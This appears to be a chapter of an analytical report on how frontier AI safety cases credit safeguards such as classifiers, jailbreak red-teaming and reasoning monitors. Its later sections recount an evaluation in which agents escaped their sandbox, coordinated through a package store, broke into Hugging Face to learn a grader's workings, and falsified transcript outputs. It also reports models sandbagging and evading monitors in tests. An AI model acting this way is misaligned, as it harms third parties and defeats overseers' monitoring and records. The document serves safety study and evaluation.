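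Weighted credit avoids the extremes, but it takes more work to apply and leads to more argument, as the long dispute over Clinton showed. That effort may be worthwhile for a single serious event, but a European authority could hardly repeat it for every incident report.

The best default depends largely on who could have obtained the missing evidence, and how easily. The owner of the relief valve could have had it inspected at any time, so it is fair to give the valve no credit and let the owner bear the consequences. Even a careful operator may have had no good test to offer for a crew's response to a surprise blackout, or for equipment that the accident destroyed. A weighted estimate with a stated range describes those cases better than zero credit does. Presumed credit is defensible for sorting large numbers of incidents if the authority publishes how much its totals would change had the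 assumed barriers failed.

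## How AI safety cases claim credit for safeguards

The developer of an AI system knows more about its safeguards than outsiders do and chooses which test results to publish. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues wrote that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general systems, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They proposed safety cases as one way to do so.

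Frontier developers rely mainly on six kinds of safeguard. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Input and output classifiers are separate models that screen what users ask and what the assistant answers, and block whatever looks dangerous. Account checks establish who a user is and let the developer ban people who keep asking for dangerous help. Activity monitoring uses software, and sometimes people, to check what a model does, especially when it uses tools, for signs of attack or misbehaviour. Sandboxing runs the model in an isolated environment that should keep it away from the internet and other systems. Weight security protects the files that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without most of the other safeguards.

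A safety case starts with a claim, for example that an assistant will not help amateurs cause mass harm. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an expert's opinion. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the main claim.

A developer whose model is too weak to cause the harm needs no credit for safeguards, just as Westinghouse needed none once it had concluded that the pellets in its drain could not start a chain reaction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in April, makes this kind of argument. OpenAI had the model search widely used software for security flaws, sometimes for days. The model never produced a complete working attack on its own, which helped OpenAI rule out "Critical", the higher of its two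 danger levels for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak, so the case for releasing Astra had to rest on the safeguards and the model's own behavior.

### A published example

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could do serious harm without safeguards. Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as a way to connect safeguard tests to decisions.

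The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase the expected amount of large-scale harm by more than a set threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along one known path to harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- The safeguards and the developer's policies keep the risk from that path below the threshold.
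- The safeguards stay in place and keep working.

The hypothetical developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. It also pays people who report jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give forbidden answers) and retrains the assistant and its classifiers on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to harm. The developer then pays a red team to get them answered despite the safeguards, and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve that shows how many requests that person got answered after a given number of hours.

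Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer uses the results to work out how much time to add.

### From hours of effort to yearly risk

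The developer now knows roughly how long it takes to evade the safeguards, but it still needs to know whether that would stop anyone. Clymer and colleagues answer this with an "uplift model". If a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) their chance of success after time t, the expected yearly harm is

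a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The assistant's contribution is the harm expected with it minus the harm expected without it. (As printed, the formula for the case without an assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which must be a slip.)

The red team's results enter through p(t). Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant, and that evading the safeguards for r requests takes an additional time E(r). Then

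p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, the novice makes the same progress as before but takes longer. Suppose someone makes five requests a day and needs two extra days to get all five past the safeguards. Work that took 30 days now takes 90. With ten attempts a year and some invented success rates, the calculation looks like this:

| Time the novice is willing to spend | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it unprotected | Success with safeguards |
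|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 90 days | 30% | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 270 days | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.39 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.06, so the safeguards get about as much credit as a device with a failure probability of 0.15. But no safeguard in this example fails 15% of the time. The credit comes from people giving up, so it depends as much on their patience as on the safeguards.

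It also depends on whether the novice has to spend the extra time again on every request. A universal jailbreak works on any question, so an attacker needs to find only one. If finding one took ten days, people willing to spend 90 or 270 days would lose little of their time, and most of the 0.39 would return. The developer in the example therefore has to keep looking for jailbreaks after release and respond when it finds one.

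Clymer and colleagues allow one month for that response, a period they call arbitrary. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all protection. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use the help. A one-month response would then be fast enough if the developer learned of the jailbreak within the first two months. If the jailbreak circulated privately for longer, the response would come too late, and the safeguard would have failed unnoticed, like the standby pump between tests.

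### What the example takes on trust

Most of the supporting claims rest on something other than measurement:

| What has to be true | What supports it in the example |
|---|---|
| Only novices on one path could push the risk over the threshold | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities |
| The test requests resemble those of real novices | Expert assessment |
| The red team is more capable than a typical novice | How the developer hires, pays and equips it |
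| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments about what models want and can do |
| The figures for attempts, patience and success are cautious | Expert assessment |
| The developer fixes a dangerous deployment within a month | Its own written policies |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written commitments, and the view that no outsider is likely to remove them |

The red team's hours are the main direct measurement of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with very uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but think developers can make all of them cautious. One such assumption is that novices would make the same requests in the same order as before, however hard some requests had become.

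The estimated risk is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage per success, so if the experts are wrong about either by a factor of ten, the estimate is too. The relative credit of 0.15 would stay the same, because both figures cancel out. The uplift model is therefore better suited to comparing two sets of safeguards than to showing that either set keeps the risk below a fixed threshold.

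Even in this idealised case, the red team faces slightly different safeguards from the public. The developer retrains them after every three successful requests or every 24 hours during the test, but only every 24 hours in normal use. This makes the safeguards stronger in the test than in use, although Clymer and colleagues call the change conservative. The difference is harmless only if the experts are right that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day.

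The one-month response is untested, like the shut-off procedure that had not been drilled at the plant with the faulty sensor. The example recommends drills in a footnote but does not include them in its evidence.

The claim that the model behaves normally in tests has held up least well. In 2025 it rested partly on the fact that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, later examined GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. OpenAI reports that 22.1% of the model's samples contained clear remarks suggesting that it thought its alignment was being tested, compared with 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of two previous models. These remarks make the model's good results harder to interpret, though they do not prove that it behaved better because of the test. The example's other argument still seems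 sound: a model with harmful goals of its own would have little reason to help amateurs with this particular crime.

### Four gaps in verification

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps, which Clymer and colleagues follow. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes them, gathers evidence about them, continues testing them after release, and argues that the evidence is sufficient. A developer can take all five steps and still claim credit for a safeguard that nobody outside the company has checked in its final form.

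The clearest case is GPT-5.5's protection against misuse for hacking. The UK institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but it states in the system card that the institute could not verify the final configuration because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration issue. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute gave the same account.

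The institute's last usable result was therefore a failure. The updates may well have fixed the problem, and OpenAI's internal safety group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. But OpenAI released the model without the institute's confirmation, whereas the owner of the gas detector had to treat the detector as degraded until it passed an evaluation.

In other cases the only evidence comes from the developer. OpenAI organised campaigns, some on hacking and others on biological weapons, in which outside experts attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from these campaigns. This is better evidence than a purely internal test because outsiders made the attacks, but the system card does not give the number of jailbreaks or name anyone outside OpenAI who confirmed the result.

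A test can also use weaker attackers than the safeguard will face. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working. A real attacker can start from the same known examples and alter them until one works. For Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked, but also ran new automated attacks, which makes the evidence stronger. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed a recorded incident through its new monitoring system. This replay also tested a safeguard against an attack OpenAI already knew.

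Finally, a developer may reuse an old assurance for a new model. The GPT-5.5 card's passage on weight security refers back to the card for GPT-5.3 Codex and reports no new test. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 93% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 80%, so the same controls had to protect something more valuable to a thief. OpenAI also generally applied its results for GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model but does more computation in parallel. This is a reasonable shortcut, and OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter.

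Tests with safeguards removed measure what a model can do, though they are easily mistaken for tests of the safeguards. The UK institute and its American counterpart both received a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer hacking requests, so that they could measure its capabilities. Tests of GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers switched off serve the same purpose. In the uplift model, such results help to estimate the success curve for an unprotected assistant, and therefore how much the safeguards have to prevent.

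### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another model, can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. It matters a great deal for how much credit a safety case can give a monitor, because OpenAI found that monitors with access to the reasoning were substantially more informative than those that saw only a model's actions.

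In April, OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 about as monitorable as its other recent models. By September, it was reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for Astra, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes tests under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade the monitors. Under the adversarial conditions, according to OpenAI, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors.

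Astra also had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. Forkast reports that the measure of this control rose from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request can also leave out whatever a monitor looks for.

OpenAI gives several reasons to interpret this cautiously. The worst results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also judged Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

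The drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it seems, because a monitor that misses more misbehaviour also raises fewer flags. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of one model's misbehaviour but only 45% of another's. If both misbehave equally often, the second will receive half as many flags. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, such as tests of whether it respects security boundaries. But if the monitor in the simulation relied on the model's reasoning, the flag count cannot show how much of the drop came from better behaviour rather than poorer detection.

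Readable reasoning also resembles the nearly empty tank in some ways. It helps the monitor, but a developer cannot count on the next model having it without taking steps to preserve it. OpenAI calls preserving it a core goal of its research. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has since recommended, among other measures, hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that score a model in training. If graders could see the reasoning and penalised bad plans, the model might learn to stop writing them down. Hiding the reasoning would be a management measure in NRC's terms. It deserves some credit, but monitorability fell when OpenAI was already trying to preserve it.

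The cause of the fall is less clear. Forkast links it to a new design that does more of the model's computation in a form people cannot read. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra's own reasoning worried them less than the precedent, because other developers might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of those experts, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

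OpenAI has monitors that depend less on what the model writes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. These time limits could support a safety case if OpenAI published how often it meets them and what share of real problems the classifiers detect.

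### Safety cases before training

Clymer and colleagues wrote their example for a finished product. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applied the idea earlier, during training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

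Several of its guidelines would produce the kind of evidence accident investigators look for. Developers should store tamper-proof records of what their agents did, and use versions of the model in training to attack its own sandbox, according to The Indian Express. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and stop if this passes a set limit. The guidelines do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

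IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, so the response would depend less on people than the one-month promise in the published example does. The vetoes are worth less as an independent check because all the reviewers the article lists work for the developer and share its interest in finishing the run.

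By 18 November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on the model to behave well. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

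OpenAI's test for release is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase it used for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither model's card gives a frequency for that risk. The NRC based its rating of the Clinton failure on numbers that Exelon could dispute, whereas OpenAI's use of "sufficiently" provides no calculation to dispute.

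InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every company should prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of ability. For the first such level, the leaders want the criteria to focus on monitorability, the property that had declined in Astra. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

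Other bodies are still working out what to require. In October, the AI Security Institute published the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need, and committed to developing them with industry. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, in which the company had promised to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. That promise puts the burden of proof on the developer, though Anthropic would also have been the first to judge what counted as acceptable.

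### How far the engineering tests carry over

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines frontier safety cases from the viewpoint of safety-critical industries that have used them for much longer. Those industries often multiply failure probabilities, but doing so is usually wrong for AI safeguards, sometimes simply because of how the parts are connected.

GPT-5.5's conversation monitor has two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about cybersecurity, and only then does a slower model decide whether to block the answer. Suppose each stage misses 5% of dangerous content. Somebody who took them for two independent layers would multiply 0.05 by 0.05 and expect the system to miss 1 case in 400. But the second stage never sees what the first one misses, so both have to work:

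0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

The system misses nearly 10%, about twice as much as either stage alone. The two stages together amount to one layer, although OpenAI has a good reason to use the first, which saves it from running the slower model on every conversation.

Safeguards that each get a separate chance to block an answer can still share a weakness. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer trains the assistant and both its classifiers on the same newly found jailbreaks. All three get better at stopping those attacks but may miss the same new one. The red team attacks refusal training and the classifiers together, so a shared weakness would reduce the hours it needs to get past them, and the example doesn't have to multiply their separate failure probabilities. This is a strength of the method that a developer would lose by testing each layer separately and combining the results.

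Failure rates are harder to find. Six hours of expert work is a useful measure of difficulty but not a probability of failure on demand. OpenAI did publish rates for the monitor that looks for misbehaviour in its own coding agents. The monitor scored 21 real transcripts of serious misbehaviour ten times each and rated the misbehaviour as serious 97.6% of the time. Repeated scoring tests the monitor's consistency but adds no new cases, so even if it had caught all 21 every time, the true miss rate could be as high as 13% at the 95% confidence level.

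The same monitor did worse on unfamiliar problems. When OpenAI removed a category of misbehaviour from its instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases in that category as serious. It rated 95% of them at the next level down or higher, but OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed the higher levels. Until OpenAI finishes the additional review stages it is building, an assessor can therefore hardly assume a failure probability below 0.5 for a new kind of misbehaviour.

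Even a well-measured rate means something different when an attacker is choosing the demands. A relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 will probably open the next time the pressure rises, and the pressure does not look for the exception. Suppose a classifier misses 1 in 100 harmful prompts, and an attacker tries 500 variations. If each has the same independent chance, at least one gets through with a probability of

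1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993

If the developer bans the account after five attempts, the probability falls to about 0.05 for each account. Most of the protection comes from the ban, even though it does not make the classifier more accurate. The credit given to the classifier therefore depends on how easily a banned user can open another account, which is why Clymer and colleagues have a separate team test the identity checks. Bans do not stop an attacker who has stolen the model's weights or who buys a working jailbreak from somebody else.

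## Judging AI safeguards after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by running commands and using software tools. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. Some of OpenAI's safeguards failed, and others were not in use during the test. OpenAI has since argued that several of the unused ones would have caught the attack. This is again a claim about safeguards that did not act, but logs of most of the attack survive, so OpenAI could run those safeguards on the logs afterwards.

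### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, and an internal research model trained to be persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Agents could install software from an internal package store, which could reach the internet.

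On 8 July, agents found a way to reach the internet through the store, and some began leaving messages there for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, attributes about 95% of the agents to the research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

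The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the attackers had altered public models or datasets.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a grader would check their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed.

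The task instructions had warned agents that only the intended method would count. That warning, a safeguard of sorts, may have made matters worse, because agents that could not solve their task honestly put their effort into disguising their cheating.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

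The store broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the managers in charge of the response either did not know about it or did not see its significance. Similarly, specialists at the Columbia fuel plant had the uranium readings for weeks before the managers learned of the problem.

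After the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the store failed. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and within about a day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Even for the same kind of attempt, three failed attempts would have been weak evidence that the safeguard worked, because at 95% confidence they are consistent with a safeguard that fails 63% of the time.

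The next alert came on 19 July, more than 11 days after the agents had regained internet access and three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. This time OpenAI stopped the evaluations. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July show that detection worked at least some of the time, and that people's response to the alerts was weaker than the detection.

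### Safeguards that OpenAI had not applied

OpenAI had switched off its usual classifiers because ExploitGym was a test of capability. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations. It makes four claims about what the missing ones would have done:

- The classifiers that screen customers' use for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe.
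- The instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.
- An automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- The current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

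Under the NRC's rules for fuel facilities, none of these safeguards could reduce the significance of the July incident, because an uncredited control counts only if it was in place at the time, and these were in place elsewhere. For example, the monitors covered the reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this evaluation. OpenAI's claims are more relevant to how dangerous the same models would be if customers used them.

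The claim about classifiers has some support from outside the company. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models from providers it did not name, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. METR's reviewers also triggered OpenAI's hacking classifiers until the company gave them access without the classifiers. Assessing the classifiers was outside METR's remit, but it thought they would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

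These accidental tests also show why OpenAI could not simply have left the classifiers on. Every ExploitGym task requires the agent to hack something, and a classifier that blocks an investigator for quoting an attack would presumably have blocked the test too. A developer that wants to measure hacking ability therefore has to rely on isolation, monitoring and people who respond to alerts.

### Three intrusions at Anthropic

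After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have gained internet access, to check whether any agents had escaped onto the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments that should have been sealed off and were run by an outside company, Irregular. The earliest took place in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

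Claude's task was to find information hidden on another machine in the exercise. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing* reports that in one case, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour.

GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* states that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had detected the activity at the time. Axios is more specific about the organisations, reporting that Anthropic had reached two of the three and that neither had noticed the activity. Any live monitoring Anthropic had on these runs therefore caught none of the three intrusions.

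Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, but the search that found them is also a safeguard, and its miss rate is unknown. If it found only half the intrusions, there were six. Anthropic could estimate the miss rate by planting records of simulated intrusions among the real records and counting how many the search finds.

### What was on, off or unknown

The table covers both companies. "Unknown" means that the safeguard faced no demand during the incident.

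| Safeguard | State at the time | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: block on direct internet access | On | Stopped a direct attempt on 9 July, but agents got round it through the package store |
| OpenAI: separation between agents | Intended, but all shared one package store | Failed |
| OpenAI: task instructions and the models' own restraint | On | Failed for most agents on the message board |
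| OpenAI: repairs of 5 and 6 July | On | Stopped three attempts, then failed |
| OpenAI: network security alerts | On | Gave warnings before the break-in and on 19 July, but did not reveal the break-in while it was happening |
| OpenAI: staff response | Available | Failed to prevent the break-in; stopped the evaluations after 19 July |
| OpenAI: monitoring of reasoning | Not running on these evaluations | Unknown; a later version flags the saved records |
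| OpenAI: hacking classifiers | Off | Unknown; would probably have blocked much of the attack, and the test |
| OpenAI: product instructions and automatic reviewer | Not applied | Unknown; early results from later tests are favourable |
| Hugging Face: intrusion detection | On | Worked, but only after agents had got in |
| Anthropic: sealed test environment | Intended, but agents could reach the internet | Failed in three known incidents |
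| Anthropic: detection during the runs | Unclear | Caught none of the three |

Developers train models to show restraint and rely on it in their safety cases, but it is easy to overlook as a safeguard. Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the action it was considering was unauthorised, paused, and went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Refusals also gave little protection here, because the other agents could continue without the one that refused.

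### Luck and other people's safeguards

Several things that OpenAI had not arranged limited the damage. For example, agents replaced a trusted file in the package store with one they controlled. If OpenAI's systems had used that file to create or restart a test machine, the agents' code would have run on it. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. The fact that the file apparently went unused was an as-found condition, like the nearly empty tank.

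At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks that some outside process ended them before their budgets ran out. OpenAI could claim credit for a safeguard if it had set a time limit to contain runaway agents, but not if a server happened to crash. Any credit should be modest, because the remaining agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials that day and copied its source code early on 13 July.

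On 13 July, agents also submitted a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, under a misleading description. The change never became part of the code. If Hugging Face requires approval for every change, that requirement is a documented control, but it gave little protection here because submitting the draft was enough to start an automated job that sent a signal out of the network.

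The same issue arises if an agent under test offers malicious code to a public software project and the project's maintainer rejects it. If the project requires every contribution to be reviewed, the rejection is a safeguard that worked. But the organisation running the test did not arrange the review, cannot check how carefully it is done, and does not know which project the next agent will choose. An assessor could reasonably count the rejection when estimating how close the public came to harm, but give the test's operator no credit for it.

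### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at the company and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They also received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the joint report for Redwood's readers, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

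The seven questions that OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on did not include whether the safeguards worked. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the most detailed outside investigation neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's claims about unused safeguards.

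OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, although METR states that the report notes any other important removals. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so they could say little about the earlier warnings. They could not query the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and they had to ask the company for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

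To test how complete the transcripts were, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, often because an agent's environment had been reset.

The agents had also altered some records. They found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false outputs. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. METR could not rule out subtler ones, or changes to the message board after agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

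This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the manipulation it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may mean that the agents could not erase or rewrite the central log, which METR did not see them do either. But if the log stored an output that was already false when it arrived, a monitor reading it would still be misled. METR did find that agents had to take visible steps to set up the deception, so a monitor that read the whole transcript had a chance of catching it.

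The reviewers could read only a small part of the transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that the misleading draft change was malicious.

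A developer that uses a model to monitor other copies of that model should expect the same weakness. If the agent wrongly concludes that an action is acceptable, the monitor may accept its argument for the same reason the agent did, which would be a common-cause failure.

The Decoder reports that shortly before this investigation, METR had called on AI companies to systematically log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The central questions METR proposed were about why agents misbehave. To judge the safeguards, an investigator would also need to know which version of each one was running and when staff had last tested it.

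### Running a monitor over saved logs

A monitor that reads text is much easier to test after an incident than the valve at Browns Ferry was. After the failure there, TVA could not send the same water through the valve again, so it built a model and struck it with hammers. A developer can give the monitor the agents' actual reasoning and commands, in order, as often as needed, and the incident has not damaged the monitor.

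OpenAI's claim that its monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day early is plausible, because the attack was anything but quiet. Fifty-three agents had posted on the main message board within three hours of its first message. Suppose that a very poor monitor had only a 10% chance of noticing each of them, and that its misses were independent. Its chance of missing all 53 would be

0.9^53 = 0.004

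Real misses are not independent, because one blind spot can make a monitor miss every agent, but the monitor would still have had thousands of chances to notice something. The result is much less informative about a single agent that quietly enters one company's systems, as in Anthropic's three cases.

OpenAI's claim is also about its "currently deployed" system, not the one it had in July. During the investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, it was tested on an attack OpenAI had already studied. A fairer test would run the July version on the logs, or the current version on an incident its developers had never seen.

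An alert more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in might still have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Agents first ran code in that customer's application about 44 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and "more than a day" could mean more or less than 44 hours.

The replay stops at the alert, and somebody would still have had to act on it. If the monitor raises the alarm in time with a probability of 0.95, and responders stop the run half the time, the chance of stopping it is

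0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

A perfect monitor would raise this only to 0.5. The figure for responders is invented, but responders did let the evaluation continue on 27 June, and OpenAI resumed testing two days after the 5 July alert. After the breach, OpenAI introduced a 30-minute rule for pausing a run, which addresses the right weakness. Drills would show whether tired staff follow the rule at night when the run is expensive.

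People are more likely to act on an alert if most alerts are genuine, and investigators cannot determine that from the logs of an attack alone. Suppose that 20,000 agents are running, 50 of them have joined a message board, and the monitor flags 95% of those and 1% of the others. It raises about 48 genuine alerts and 200 false ones, so about one in five is genuine. To estimate the false-alarm rate, OpenAI would also have to replay a large sample of harmless runs through the monitor.

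The automatic reviewer has a similar gap. In OpenAI's products, it blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. A large evaluation has no user watching each agent, so the reviewer's value there depends on how often it blocks risky actions. OpenAI also gave two accounts that differ slightly in strength. It wrote in its technical report that the reviewer would have flagged "most" of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but in its shorter article it wrote "a multitude" of them.

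### Running the models again

A developer can also repeat the test with the safeguards on and see whether the model behaves differently. This can show whether a safeguard would have prevented an action, whereas a log replay shows only whether it would have detected one. OpenAI built a test of this kind after the incident, and its reported hundredfold improvement comes from that test. It calls the experiments preliminary and writes that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can" fall this far, which suggests that the drop was not always as large. OpenAI attributes the result to the software around Codex, its coding product, in one passage of the technical report, but to the software around ChatGPT in another passage and in the article.

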